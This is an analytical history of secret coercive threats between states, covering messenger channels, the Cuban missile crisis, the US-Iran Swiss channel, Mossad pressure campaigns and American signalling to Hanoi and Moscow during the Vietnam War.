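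President Biden had Sullivan and CIA director William Burns warn Putin's senior aides. Babel's *Russia was preparing sabotage with arson attacks on the US territory* describes several calls from Sullivan to his Russian counterpart, Yuri Ushakov. The first concerned a suspected plot to kill Armin Papperger, head of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. Sullivan then told Ushakov that the administration believed Russia was also behind the incendiary devices. If the sabotage caused mass casualties, on an aircraft or elsewhere, Washington would blame Russia for "enabling terrorism", as The Moscow Times (2025) worded it. Sullivan and Burns did not specify the response, but made clear that it would escalate the shadow war between the two countries.

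The demand was less exact. Kyiv Independent's *Biden's aides warned Putin against Russia's plot to smuggle incendiary devices* (2025) describes the message as telling Putin to end the plans, but the reported penalty applied only if many people died. Read literally, the threat carried no penalty for more small warehouse fires.

Ushakov could check the accusation inside his own government, and that may have mattered more than usual. The Independent reports that American officials did not know whether Putin had ordered the operation or even knew about it, and that they used several routes to make sure the warning reached him. Charter 97 reports that some officials suspected that GRU officers were acting on their own initiative under general orders to put pressure on the West. If they were right, Putin learned something about his own subordinates from the intelligence, and he could stop them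 without reversing a decision of his own. The Americans had been similarly unsure about Taiwan, where they suspected that some scientists and officers still wanted a bomb whatever their leaders promised.

*Russian Revelation* (2025), a column in Ami Magazine, reports that the fires in Europe then stopped, "at least for now", though it is a fairly weak source for such an important point. The warnings may have worked, but other things changed too. The American homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, tightened cargo screening and pressed airlines to take more precautions. Police arrested suspects. Polish prosecutors, quoted in ABC News' *Western officials suspect Russia was behind a plot to put incendiary packages*, thought the July parcels had been a test of the route to the United States and Canada, and a test might have ended without any warning. The Russian embassy in Berlin publicly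 called the allegations "paranoia", but it would probably have done so whether or not Putin had privately told the GRU to stop.

Washington had been able to tell Taiwan which export licence was at risk. It had no comparable leverage over Moscow, so even if Ushakov accepted that the Americans knew everything about the parcels, he still had to guess what they would do about it.

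## Who can deliver a secret threat, and how do messages go wrong?

The Americans warned Putin about the parcels through several routes to make sure the message reached him. A sender usually has some choice of messenger, and the choice affects whether the target takes the threat as official, whether the terms arrive intact and whether the target can answer.

A leader's own word carries the most authority. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel 2023) quotes Nixon telling the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in May 1972 to "rely on what I say in private channel" and to ignore what anyone else told him. Ambassadors also speak for their governments, and they can report a conversation by cable the same night. Governments that would rather not be seen meeting can use their intelligence chiefs, though a lower-ranking intelligence officer may be acting without instructions.

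States that have broken off relations often use a "protecting power", a third country that looks after one state's interests in the other and carries messages between them. Sweden has done this for the United States in North Korea, according to Snopes' *Here's How Countries in Conflict, Like Iran and the US, Still Talk* (2020). Philippe Welti, who represented American interests in Tehran as the Swiss ambassador, says in Swissinfo's *How 'messenger' Switzerland deals with the US and Iran* that the channel must work at any hour, stay completely confidential and convey messages faithfully. He worried most about spoken messages, which the carrier can easily alter.

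Hotlines are faster, but both governments have to agree to set them up beforehand, as the United States and China did for the AI incident channel. Journalists, businesspeople and anonymous callers can deliver a threat without such an agreement.

| Carrier | Authority | Accuracy | Speed | Privacy | Ability to carry a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's letter or envoy | Highest | High for a letter; an envoy may improvise | Hours to days | Good, but a letter can surface later | Good; an envoy can also answer questions |
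| Ambassador | High | Good if written up at once | Hours | Good, though several officials read the cable | Good |
| Intelligence service | High from its chief, doubtful from junior officers | Good, especially on technical detail | Hours | Very good | Good |
| Neutral state | Fairly high; it can confirm who sent the message | High in writing, lower in speech | Hours | Good, but a third government knows | Good, with a delay |
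| Private go-between | Low unless an official vouches for them | Often poor | Unpredictable | Uncertain | Possible, but the reply may go astray |
| Hotline | High | High for text | Minutes | Good | Very good |
| Anonymous message | None, unless it contains proof | The words arrive intact, but nobody can explain them | Hours | Hides the sender, not the threat | Usually none |

These ratings are rough, and a lot depends on the people involved. An ambassador whom the target has trusted for years may do better than an envoy it has never met.

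### Authority and deniability

When a government sends a messenger who clearly speaks for it, it acknowledges its role, at least to the target. Hiding the official backing makes the threat easier to disown, but also gives the target a reason to ignore it.

In the earlier example, the target would halt its training run if it saw more than a 40 per cent chance that the sender would carry out a private threat. Suppose it would put that chance at 50 per cent for a genuine threat and at zero for one the messenger had invented. It would then halt only if it was more than 80 per cent sure that the messenger spoke for the sender. A target will rarely be that sure of a businessman who says he has friends in the ministry.

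A coercer mostly wants to be able to deny the threat to the public rather than to the target, since a target that doesn't know who is threatening it can't easily bargain. It therefore needs credentials that convince only the listener. A signed letter would also convince any journalist who got hold of it. A well-known official who speaks to the listener alone is just as convincing to that listener, but can deny the conversation if the listener reveals it.

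A messenger can also seem to have more authority than he has. During the Cuban missile crisis, the television journalist John Scali was meeting Aleksandr Feklisov, a Soviet embassy official. The FBI told Scali that Feklisov was the KGB's station chief in Washington, according to the Cold War International History Project. On 26 October 1962 Feklisov asked for an urgent lunch, and the two men discussed a settlement in which the Soviets would remove their missiles and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. The White House took this as an offer from Khrushchev because it assumed that a man of Feklisov's rank was acting on instructions. Each man later said that the other had proposed the settlement, and historians have found no sign that Moscow had authorised Feklisov to make an offer.

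### Delhi, May 1953

By the spring of 1953, talks to end the Korean War had stalled over what to do with prisoners who refused to go home. The United States had no diplomatic relations with Communist China, but India did, and its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, often dealt with the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai. In May, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, visited Nehru in Delhi.

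In *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, Dulles (1953) recorded saying that if the talks on Korea failed, American forces would probably fight harder and the war might well spread. He added in a note, "I assumed this would be relayed." His account of the discussion of Korea does not mention nuclear weapons.

Nehru raised the warning again the next day and said that if the fighting intensified, it would be difficult to know where it might end. This gave Dulles a good opportunity to explain the threat, but his second *Memorandum of Conversation* (1953) records that he "made no comment and allowed the topic to drop".

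Dulles later described a much clearer message. He told *Life* magazine in 1956 that he had given Beijing an "unmistakable warning" that the United States would use nuclear weapons, as Dingman recounts in *Atomic Diplomacy During the Korean War*. The Week (2021) reports that Dulles named Nehru as the intermediary and bases in Manchuria as the targets. Nehru denied passing on a nuclear threat. Washington also approached the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that month, but told its ambassador not to appear to threaten him.

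The Americans could be precise when they wanted to be. On 24 May an American diplomat in Delhi gave India's foreign secretary a written note about the armistice proposals, according to the U.S. State Department (1953). The foreign secretary raised specific difficulties, such as whether China would accept having only Indian troops guard the prisoners. The written terms therefore led to a useful exchange, whereas the spoken threat never became any clearer.

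The armistice followed on 27 July. In *Ending the Korean War*, Barnes says the traditional Western explanation for the end of the war is Eisenhower's election and his willingness to consider atomic warfare. But Stalin had died in March, and his successors wanted to end the war. It is unclear whether Beijing received any threat through Nehru, so the case can hardly show that such a threat worked. If Nehru did relay what Dulles told him, the Chinese heard only that the war might expand.

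### Washington, October 1962

Historians can compare both sides' records of a secret threat that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, delivered on 27 October 1962. Soviet missile bases in Cuba were nearly ready, and a missile had shot down an American reconnaissance plane over the island that day, killing the pilot. Khrushchev had just demanded that the United States withdraw its missiles from Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to his office.

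Dobrynin reported his meeting with Robert Kennedy to Moscow the same day (*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, 1962). Kennedy wrote his own account for the secretary of state three days later (*Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, 1962).

| | Kennedy's memorandum | Dobrynin's cable |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | If the Soviets did not remove the bases, "we would remove them" | The United States was determined to get rid of the bases, if necessary by bombing them |
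| Deadline | A commitment by the next day; "not an ultimatum" but a statement of fact | An answer the next day if possible; "a request, and not an ultimatum" |
| Offer on Cuba | No invasion from American soil, if Cuba and the Communists ended subversion elsewhere in the region | No invasion, and an end to the naval quarantine |
| Missiles in Turkey | No deal was possible; someone crossed out a sentence about settling such matters in four or five months | The president saw no insurmountable difficulty, needed four or five months and could say nothing in public |

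The main parts of the threat reached Moscow: what the Americans wanted removed, how soon they wanted an answer and what they might do otherwise. But the deadline arrived in a softer form, and the condition about subversion is missing from Dobrynin's cable. Dobrynin may have softened the deadline, since he had told Kennedy that his government would never accept an ultimatum, but Kennedy may equally have used gentler words than he later wrote down.

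The Soviet record is the more reliable one on Turkey. *Thirteen Days*, Kennedy's posthumous memoir, also denied that there had been a deal. At a 1989 conference in Moscow, Theodore Sorensen, who had edited the book, admitted cutting a "very explicit" reference to the deal from Kennedy's diary. The National Security Archive sets these versions side by side and quotes Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who recalled telephoning Kennedy that evening to stress that he should pass on the point about Turkey only as information. Kennedy replied that Dobrynin was already with him and that they had talked.

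The message changed again in Khrushchev's memoirs. Dobrynin had reported Kennedy's remark that some generals and others were "itching for a fight". Khrushchev wrote that Kennedy had said the army might overthrow the president and seize power. Rusk thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or deliberately misused it.

On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. *Protocol No. 63* (1962), the minutes of the Soviet leadership's meeting that day, lists Dobrynin's report as the third item, so Khrushchev may already have been close to a decision when he heard it. He also had Kennedy's formal letter and could see American forces gathering around Cuba. Framel concludes that private and public signals worked together in this crisis. In his reading, Kennedy and Khrushchev found some of the private signals credible even though each knew the other might bluff.

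Khrushchev then tried to get the promise about Turkey in writing. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962) describes how Robert Kennedy handed back Khrushchev's letter on 30 October. Kennedy confirmed the understanding but said that nobody knew "where and when such letters can surface", and that this one could ruin his political career. To reassure Dobrynin, he said that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand, and that Dobrynin could ask Rusk or Llewellyn Thompson, a specialist on the Soviet Union, who both knew about the understanding. Dobrynin asked Kennedy to confirm the understanding once more and took the letter back, because he thought that refusing would weaken what Kennedy had just said.

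Kennedy could do without the letter because nobody in Moscow doubted that he spoke for his brother. The Soviets could have told the world about the promise, but the American officials who approved it had decided that any Soviet reference to it would void it. The missiles left Turkey by the following April. A less familiar messenger making the same promise without a letter might have found it much harder to be believed.

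### Tehran, January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed General Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the Quds Force, Iran's main military arm abroad. The United States immediately sent Iran a message through Switzerland, which has represented American interests there since 1980.

Neither government has published the text, and Iranian officials described it differently. The Times of Israel's *Iran says US has asked for 'proportionate response' to Soleimani's killing* (2020) quotes the deputy commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Ali Fadavi, as saying that the Americans had told Iran to take revenge "in proportion to what we did". It also reports that the foreign minister, Javad Zarif, called the message foolish and said that the Swiss envoy had received a written reply the same evening. But Israel National News quotes a deputy foreign minister, Mohsen Baharvand,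 as saying that Washington had demanded that Iran not respond at all. All three had reason to make the Americans sound either arrogant or frightened.

The Swiss have not settled the question. In Swissinfo's *Swiss diplomat to Tehran summoned after Iranian general killed* (2020), the foreign ministry says only that the channel "is fulfilling its function". Swissinfo's *Who is Trump's Swiss postman in Tehran?* explains that the Swiss keep the work confidential to maintain both sides' trust. A neutral carrier that corrected one side's public account of a message would soon lose its role as intermediary.

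Five days later, Iran fired more than a dozen missiles at two Iraqi bases that housed American troops, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2020). The strike killed no Americans, though many suffered brain injuries. In its *Letter dated 8 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020), Iran's Mission to the UN called the response "measured and proportionate" and said the response had concluded. The wording matches Fadavi's version of the American message, but the match proves little because states that claim self-defence routinely call their actions proportionate.

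Crisis Group's *The Urgent Need for a U.S.-Iran Hotline* (2020) credits the Swiss channel with helping to stop the escalation, because it let Washington state its red lines promptly and let Iran confirm receipt and reply. That seems plausible, but both governments were also signalling in public: President Trump threatened on Twitter to hit Iranian sites, and Zarif tweeted soon after the missile strike that Iran did not want war. The private message may have mattered mainly because it was calmer than the tweets. Even Welti, in the commentary *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran* (2026), can only infer that both sides sent more measured messages through the Swiss.

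The channel was too slow for some purposes. When Iran detained ten American sailors in 2016, Secretary of State John Kerry reached his Iranian counterpart, Zarif, by phone within half an hour. The two knew each other well from the nuclear talks, and they spoke at least five times in about ten hours. By 2020 Washington had sanctioned Zarif, and Crisis Group worried that two ships might start shooting before diplomats could exchange messages. The United States had tried to set up a military hotline with Iran, but the attempt failed in 2011, reportedly in part because the Revolutionary Guards thought it would legitimise the American presence in the Gulf.

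The United States and Iran set up a more direct line only after another war. They did so in June 2026, during talks in Switzerland, to avoid incidents in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Iran Herald's *Switzerland welcomes constructive progress made in US-Iran talks*. A week later, RIA Novosti (2026) reported that, according to Iran's foreign ministry, the two countries now had a political channel but still no military one.

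### Threats to a family and to firms

Governments have also coerced individuals and companies, which have no embassies to receive a message. In the early 1960s, West German specialists were helping Egypt build rockets that could reach Israel, and the Mossad tried to frighten them into leaving. A parcel bomb killed five people at an Egyptian rocket factory in November 1962, and another badly injured a secretary.

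The Israeli agent Joseph Ben-Gal and Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had worked for the Egyptians before changing sides, then approached Heidi Goercke, whose father Paul worked on the rockets' guidance. They met her at a hotel in Basel on 2 March 1963, urged her to persuade her father to come home, and made it clear that he would be in danger if he stayed.

The message was easy to understand, and the earlier bombs made it easy to believe. But Goercke had gone to the police, who watched the meeting and arrested both men that day. A Basel court convicted them in June but sentenced them to only two months, which they had already served. The political damage was greater, because Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, who wanted good relations with West Germany, fell out with the Mossad's director, Isser Harel, over the public campaign against the scientists that followed the arrests. Harel resigned before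 the end of March. Most of the Germans left Egypt over the next few years, but it is hard to say how many left out of fear, because by then West Germany was offering them work at home and the rocket programme was in trouble.

In 1981 someone tried a similar approach on European firms that were supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme, this time without identifying themselves. Bombs exploded in February at the home of a manager of the Swiss company CORA Engineering, in May at the West German firm Wälischmiller, and in November at the home of the engineer Heinz Mebus, killing his dog. Anonymous callers threatened other suppliers and told one that what had happened to Wälischmiller could happen to it too. Previously unknown groups that said they opposed nuclear weapons in South Asia claimed responsibility.

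Investigators never established who was behind the attacks. Many people suspected the Mossad. In January 2022 the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* reported research by Adrian Hänni, who thought Israeli involvement likely but had found no conclusive proof. The strongest evidence came from the head of the Swiss company VAT, who had told the police that a man called David, from the Israeli embassy in West Germany, had urged him to give up this business and go into textiles. His account, if accurate, shows an Israeli interest in stopping the sales, but not who planted the explosives.

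The suppliers responded in different ways. CORA reportedly gave up its Pakistani business after the bombing. Friedrich Tinner, VAT's export manager, left to start his own firm and kept supplying the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. Mebus reportedly helped arrange a sale of Khan's technology to Iran in 1987. A company may well drop a contract to protect its staff, but a government can usually find another supplier. Pakistan kept buying elsewhere and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

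### How messages go wrong

Messages become more distorted as more people relay them. A warning from Dulles to Mao through Nehru might have had to pass from Nehru to his ambassador in Beijing, then to a Chinese official and finally to Mao. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message goes through four handovers and each preserves a given term correctly 95 per cent of the time. A single term then arrives intact about 81 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, all the terms of a six-term message arrive intact only about 29 per cent of the time. A written text prevents most of these errors but can leak. Crisis Group calls the danger a "telephone game" and thinks it is worse when the officers at either end differ in rank and authority.

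Doubt about the messenger's authority is easier to remove if the target can check with someone else, as Dobrynin could with Rusk and Thompson, but each person who can vouch for the message can also expose it. Even a messenger who has authority during the talks may truthfully promise that the threats will stop and then find that his own government won't let him keep his word. Bjola (2014), in *Secret Diplomacy and the "Dirty Hand" Problem*, notes that secrecy can lead negotiators to overestimate what they can carry out once opponents at home find out.

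The recipient often exposes a secret message. Heidi Goercke went to the police, and Iranian officials described Washington's message on television within a day. Robert Kennedy gave Moscow a reason to keep his promise about Turkey secret, because Khrushchev would lose the concession if he revealed it. The recipient of a threat has no such reason unless it gains something by yielding in private.

A target that cannot find out what a threat means has to act on its best guess. It may have no way to reach the sender, as with the anonymous calls of 1981, or the messenger may be unable to answer questions, a problem that limited the Canadian diplomat Blair Seaborn when he carried American messages to Hanoi. Sometimes the sender prefers to stay vague. When Nehru raised the threat with Dulles in person, Dulles chose not to give a clearer answer, which might have committed the United States to a wider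 war.

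## How did Hanoi and Moscow read secret American signals in the Vietnam War?

In 1964, while Blair Seaborn was carrying American messages to Hanoi, commandos trained and supplied by the United States were raiding the North Vietnamese coast. American officials meant the messages and raids to make North Vietnam stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. Few other attempts to combine covert attacks with private demands are so well documented. Much of the record is in the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, compiled in the late 1960s.

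A secret signal can fail in four ways. The target may not notice it, may not know who sent it, may not understand what the sender wants, or may understand and refuse. A more noticeable or explicit signal might fix the first three problems, but a target that understands and refuses will change its mind only if the sender makes a bigger threat or a smaller demand.

### The raids

The CIA had been sending agents into North Vietnam since 1961. In *The Way We Do Things*, an internal CIA history, Ahern (2005) judges the programme an outright failure. North Vietnam's security service captured most of the teams and made some of their radio operators keep transmitting, so Hanoi knew about American-sponsored sabotage well before 1964.

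In January 1964 Bundy told President Johnson, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that the sabotage of the past year and a half had been "most disappointing", but recommended more of it. Johnson's other advisers agreed, though they expected different results. McNamara was highly enthusiastic, while the CIA's director, John McCone, foresaw no great results. Rusk thought that 98 per cent of the problem lay inside South Vietnam, but that raids would help persuade Hanoi that the Americans did not intend to quit.

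Johnson approved the programme, Operation Plan 34A, on 16 January, and it began on 1 February. The first volume of the Pentagon Papers' *Military Pressures Against NVN* describes how a committee under General Victor Krulak chose the least risky items from a catalogue of 2,062 operations and arranged them in three phases over a year. The first phase included spy flights, leaflets, radio propaganda and about 20 acts of destruction. Later phases would extend to targets important to North Vietnam's industry. The committee called this "progressively escalating pressure" and hoped that Hanoi would give up the insurgency to protect its new factories.

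Several officials who reviewed the plan doubted it would work. The American commander in the Pacific thought only air attacks and a few other operations had any chance of changing Hanoi's mind. The Board of National Estimates, which wrote formal intelligence forecasts, examined 13 of the proposed operations and concluded that they would not change North Vietnamese policy even if all of them succeeded. Krulak's own committee warned that people toughened by years of war would not give in easily unless the damage was very great. The South Vietnamese carried out few successful raids between February and May and could not manage anything larger than what the Pentagon Papers call "pin pricks".

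The planners also disagreed about how visible the sponsor should be. The Board warned that at least three of the operations were too big for South Vietnam to deny plausibly. Krulak's committee thought it might help psychologically if South Vietnam openly acknowledged some of them as retaliation. The State Department's representative wanted only raids that both governments could deny.

### The ultimatum that Seaborn never carried

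Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador in Saigon, wanted to give Hanoi explicit terms. In February he proposed a secret approach to North Vietnam. The United States would demand an end to support for the Viet Cong, offer economic aid and threaten strikes. If Hanoi refused, Washington would carry out the strikes without publicly admitting to them. In May he suggested that if the Viet Cong committed a serious enough act of terrorism, South Vietnamese aircraft might hit a target in the North just before the Canadian envoy arrived. He cabled that the aim with Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, was "getting him to change his behavior", not destroying him. He added that if the Americans devastated the whole country, nobody would be left to pressure.

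The cables in the Pentagon Papers' *Negotiations, 1965-1966* show that Washington rejected the main parts of this plan. It thought it would have to acknowledge substantial attacks, because once they became public "the finger would point straight at us". It was also reluctant to have the Canadians warn Hanoi of punishment, since the Canadians might then ask exactly what the Americans were planning.

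Joseph Mendenhall, a State Department official, drafted a precise ultimatum dated 1 June. He wrote it on the assumption that Washington had decided to attack the North, which it had not, and he advised against giving the ultimatum to the Canadians until Seaborn had sounded out Hanoi. The message Seaborn delivered on 18 June was much vaguer.

| Term | Mendenhall's draft | What Seaborn conveyed |
|---|---|---|
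| Demand | All armed resistance in South Vietnam must stop | North Vietnam must keep to its own territory |
| Deadline | One week | None, but American patience was running out |
| Penalty | Air and naval attacks until Hanoi agreed | The war might spread north, and the North would then suffer the greatest devastation |
| Inducements | Food aid, trade, diplomatic recognition and withdrawal of all but 350 American military advisers within a year | A hint at the benefits that Yugoslavia and Poland enjoyed |
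| Test of compliance | Whether the fighting actually stopped | None |

Mendenhall had also thought about how Hanoi could give in without humiliation. It could send its orders to the Viet Cong secretly, and the Americans could announce their concessions gradually over three months so that no one would have to see a bargain.

### Hanoi, June 1964

Canada served with India and Poland on the commission that supervised the 1954 Geneva agreements on Vietnam, so Seaborn had an ordinary reason to visit Hanoi. He met the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, for an hour and a half. To prove his authority, he showed Pham his letter of instructions from the Canadian prime minister, Lester Pearson. Pham read it carefully, then quickly read it again.

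Seaborn reported that he had made the American points "explicitly and without circumlocution". When he said that Washington saw Vietnam as a test of its resistance to guerrilla subversion worldwide, Pham laughed and said he appreciated that. Pham agreed that an American defeat would probably start a chain reaction, but said the stakes were just as high for the southern insurgents and their supporters. He called for an American withdrawal, a neutral government in the South that included the insurgents' political organisation, and eventual reunification.

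Pham then said he was glad that the United States did not intend to attack the North. Seaborn corrected him, saying it might feel obliged to. Pham replied that North Vietnam was a socialist country and that its people would rise up, but he promised not to provoke the Americans.

Seaborn concluded that Pham had understood both the message and how seriously Washington took the matter. He was less sure that Pham believed the threat, since an attack on the North might start a world war. He also thought North Vietnam's leaders were convinced that no level of military action would bring the Americans success.

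Pham had noticed commando activity and blamed the United States for it. He complained of daily incursions across the border with Laos by aircraft and by "commando units bent on sabotage". But he was objecting to American intervention in Laos, and he did not treat the incursions as part of the punishment that Seaborn had just described. Seaborn had no instructions to make that connection for him. The second volume of the Pentagon Papers' *Military Pressures Against NVN* describes Seaborn as conveying the "portent" of the covert pressures. That overstates what he did, because he delivered a threat while the raids were going on and left Pham to guess that the two were connected.

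### The Gulf of Tonkin

The raids soon led to a naval clash. According to the Defense Department's *Chronology of Events*, two fast boats shelled the North Vietnamese island of Hon Me on the night of 30 July, and American eavesdroppers picked up the North Vietnamese patrol boats' response. The American destroyer *Maddox* was in the Gulf on a separate mission to collect electronic intelligence. The NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, describes the raids and the destroyer patrols as converging in the Gulf in early August. On 2 August, three North Vietnamese boats attacked the *Maddox*.

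The Pentagon Papers suggest that the crews attacked the destroyer because they mistook it for a South Vietnamese vessel. In a taped telephone call reprinted by Historians Against the War, an activist group, however, Johnson said he suspected the attack was a response to the covert raids. According to the same page, a military historian from Hanoi said in 1997 that a local commander had acted on his own initiative. If so, the attack is weak evidence of how North Vietnam's leaders interpreted the raids.

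South Vietnamese boats raided the coast again on the night of 3 August. The next night, American officers reported a second attack on the destroyers. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the NSA, later concluded from the intercepts that it never happened. Johnson's advisers believed at the time that it had, and the National Security Council met to plan reprisals. The State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National Security Council* record McCone's explanation that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively to our attacks on their off-shore islands". Rusk said, "We have been trying to get a signal to Hanoi and Peking", and suggested that the American response might be that signal. After six months of raids, Rusk apparently didn't think the message had got through.

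American aircraft bombed the North Vietnamese patrol boats and their bases on 5 August. Two days later Taylor, who had replaced Lodge as ambassador, asked for guidance in *Telegram From the Embassy in Vietnam to the Department of State* because the raiding boats had dispersed and needed to reassemble. Washington told the embassy to hold off on further raids, and Johnson did not reauthorise them until October. A North Vietnamese officer would have seen the raids stop after North Vietnam attacked a destroyer, then resume two months later for no obvious reason. He could hardly have concluded that the raids would stop if Hanoi abandoned the Viet Cong.

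Seaborn saw Pham again on 13 August with a new American message, which two late changes had made vaguer. The first draft warned that if North Vietnam persisted it could "expect to continue to suffer the consequences". Rusk had the words "to continue" taken out, so that the sentence no longer presented past attacks as part of the punishment. Seaborn delivered the threat almost word for word, but he left out the last two points, on instructions that presumably came from Ottawa. These were that Hanoi knew what it must do to restore peace, and that the United States could measure North Vietnam's part in the war and would be watching for its response.

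The American message also denied that any destroyer had been involved in attacks on North Vietnamese islands, to stop Pham linking the patrols to the raids. The denial may have been necessary to justify the reprisals, but it was an odd thing to emphasise if Washington wanted him to see the raids as American pressure.

Pham was furious. He said that the Americans had reached an impasse in the South and were carrying the war north to escape it, and that Johnson also had an election to win. This was unfair to Johnson in some ways, but American officials did value strikes on the North partly because they raised morale in Saigon. Pham expected more attacks. Seaborn saw air-raid drills, new trenches and brick bunkers, and heard of plans to evacuate women and children. American analysts later came to believe that Hanoi sent its first organised army units into the South that same month. Hanoi had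 been preparing the units since April, so it may have decided to send them before the reprisals.

Pham asked to keep the channel open and told Seaborn to go on bringing American messages, however unpleasant. He evidently had no trouble seeing that the Americans were using Seaborn's visits to communicate.

### Eight aircraft a week

In December 1964 Johnson approved a cautious increase in pressure on North Vietnam. One part was Barrel Roll, in which armed American jets flew over Laos looking for targets on communist supply routes. Many of Johnson's senior advisers thought that carefully calculated amounts of force would bring predictable responses from Hanoi, and that small amounts would be persuasive because they implied larger ones to come.

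Barrel Roll began on 14 December with only two missions of four aircraft each in the first week. The planners had expected the number of missions to rise every week, but McNamara's figure for the first week became the norm through January. The administration decided not to announce the missions unless it lost an aircraft. The Lao air force was already bombing the same routes in American-supplied propeller planes, sometimes with American fighters flying cover. The third volume of the Pentagon Papers' *Military Pressures Against NVN* reports that Hanoi apparently did not distinguish the American strikes from the Lao ones until well into January.

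When the bombing switched from Lao to American aircraft, the people being bombed experienced only a slight increase. Under the shared conventions for reading covert action, the switch should have been noticeable as a change in kind, and it probably looked that way to officials in Washington, who had argued about it for months.

Johnson did not use his private channel to explain the change. Seaborn visited Hanoi shortly before the strikes began, with instructions to add nothing to what he had said in August. Pham saw him at a social gathering and avoided discussing business. On 24 December, the Viet Cong bombed an American officers' billet in Saigon and killed two Americans. The new policy provided for a reprisal against the North in such a case, and the military commanders and Taylor asked for one, but the administration decided against it. Hanoi could notice that restraint much more easily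 than eight extra aircraft a week.

### Moscow, October 1969

Five years later, Nixon tried to influence Hanoi by alarming the Soviet Union, its most powerful supplier. In private warnings he had set a deadline of 1 November, and Kissinger had delivered one of these warnings in person to the North Vietnamese negotiator Xuan Thuy in Paris on 4 August. On 27 September Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, that the train had left the station and was heading down the track. Dobrynin replied that he hoped it was an aeroplane, which could still change course.

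Nixon's staff had planned to bomb North Vietnam heavily and mine its harbours, but by early October he had put the plan aside, partly because of opposition in his cabinet and growing protests against the war. This left him with a deadline and no attack to carry out if it passed. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri argue in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) that he used the secret alert to make the Soviets fear he might do something reckless, so that they would press Hanoi to settle. Nixon called this approach the "madman theory".

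The alert started on 13 October. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, stopped its training flights and put more armed aircraft on ground alert. Some units restricted their radio traffic, and the navy watched Soviet ships bound for North Vietnam more closely. On 27 October eighteen B-52s carrying nuclear weapons began flying patrols over the Arctic towards the Soviet Union and back.

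The planners had been told to find measures that Moscow would notice and consider unusual, but that would not threaten it. The measures also had to be cheap, require no agreement from allies and be unlikely to attract public attention. Each condition was reasonable, but together they ruled out most of what would have deterred a bluffing government from ordering such an alert. Flying armed bombers towards the Soviet Union did still carry a real risk of an accident.

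White House staff soon saw signs of success. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, wrote in his diary on 17 October that Kissinger was sending signals around the world to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Haldeman thought the signals seemed to be working, because Dobrynin had asked for an early meeting.

At that meeting, on 20 October, Dobrynin brought Nixon a proposal to begin talks on limiting nuclear weapons and a stern written message. Moscow said that trying to settle Vietnam by force was futile and dangerous, and warned Washington not to exploit the Soviet quarrel with China. The message did not mention the alert. Nixon complained at length about the lack of Soviet help over Vietnam and said the United States might have to end the war by its own methods. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that Nixon was so preoccupied with Vietnam that he could not control his emotions in front of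 a foreign ambassador.

Soviet intelligence watched American bomber bases and listened to their radio traffic, so it very probably noticed the alert. It is much less certain that Soviet leaders connected it with Vietnam. They knew what Nixon wanted because he told Dobrynin, and Dobrynin's report suggests that Nixon's manner made some impression. But no Soviet document released so far seems to connect the alert with the war. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that spring, and talks between the two governments opened the day Dobrynin saw Nixon, so Soviet generals would have had good reason to think first of China when trying to explain the alert.

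The deadline passed without Moscow delivering a settlement, and on 3 November Nixon gave a televised speech asking Americans to support a gradual withdrawal. North Vietnamese leaders may never have heard of the alert, but they could see that Nixon had not taken the "measures of great consequence and force."

### The secret bombing of Cambodia

A state can also keep a signal secret mainly from its own public. In March 1969 Nixon began bombing North Vietnamese bases in eastern Cambodia, partly to answer a communist offensive in South Vietnam and partly to show Hanoi that he would do what Johnson had refused to do. B-52s flew more than 3,600 sorties over fourteen months, while the Pentagon kept false records that placed the strikes in South Vietnam. The *New York Times* reported some of the raids in May 1969, but Congress did not learn the full story until 1973.

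The North Vietnamese knew from the first night that the Americans were bombing their bases in Cambodia, because nobody else in the war had B-52s. They could not easily protest, because they denied having troops there. Hanoi and Washington therefore both kept the bombing secret, much as the Americans and Soviets had kept secrets during the Korean War. Hanoi moved some of its bases deeper into Cambodia and kept fighting. It may have understood that Nixon was more willing to take risks than Johnson, but it could not learn from the bombing what concession would satisfy him.

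### An unclear message or an unacceptable demand?

| Signal | Noticed? | Attributed? | Understood? | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raids, 1964 | Yes | Yes | As an attack, not as a demand | No |
| Seaborn's messages, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Largely, though without a deadline | No |
| Barrel Roll, 1964–65 | The bombing, but not the change | Not until well into January | No sign of it | No |
| Nuclear alert, 1969 | Probably | Yes | Connection with Vietnam unproven | No |
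| Bombing of Cambodia, 1969–70 | Yes | Yes | As an attack on the bases; anything more is doubtful | No |

None of the five signals produced compliance. One possible reason is that the messages were unclear. The raids came without terms, Hanoi could not see what was new about Barrel Roll, and the alert might have been about China. In May 1964 American intelligence analysts had warned that the two sides might find it harder to understand each other as the action escalated.

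The other possibility is that Hanoi understood the signals well enough but chose not to comply. If North Vietnam's leaders expected to lose more by giving up the South than by being bombed, they would have defied even a threat they fully believed.

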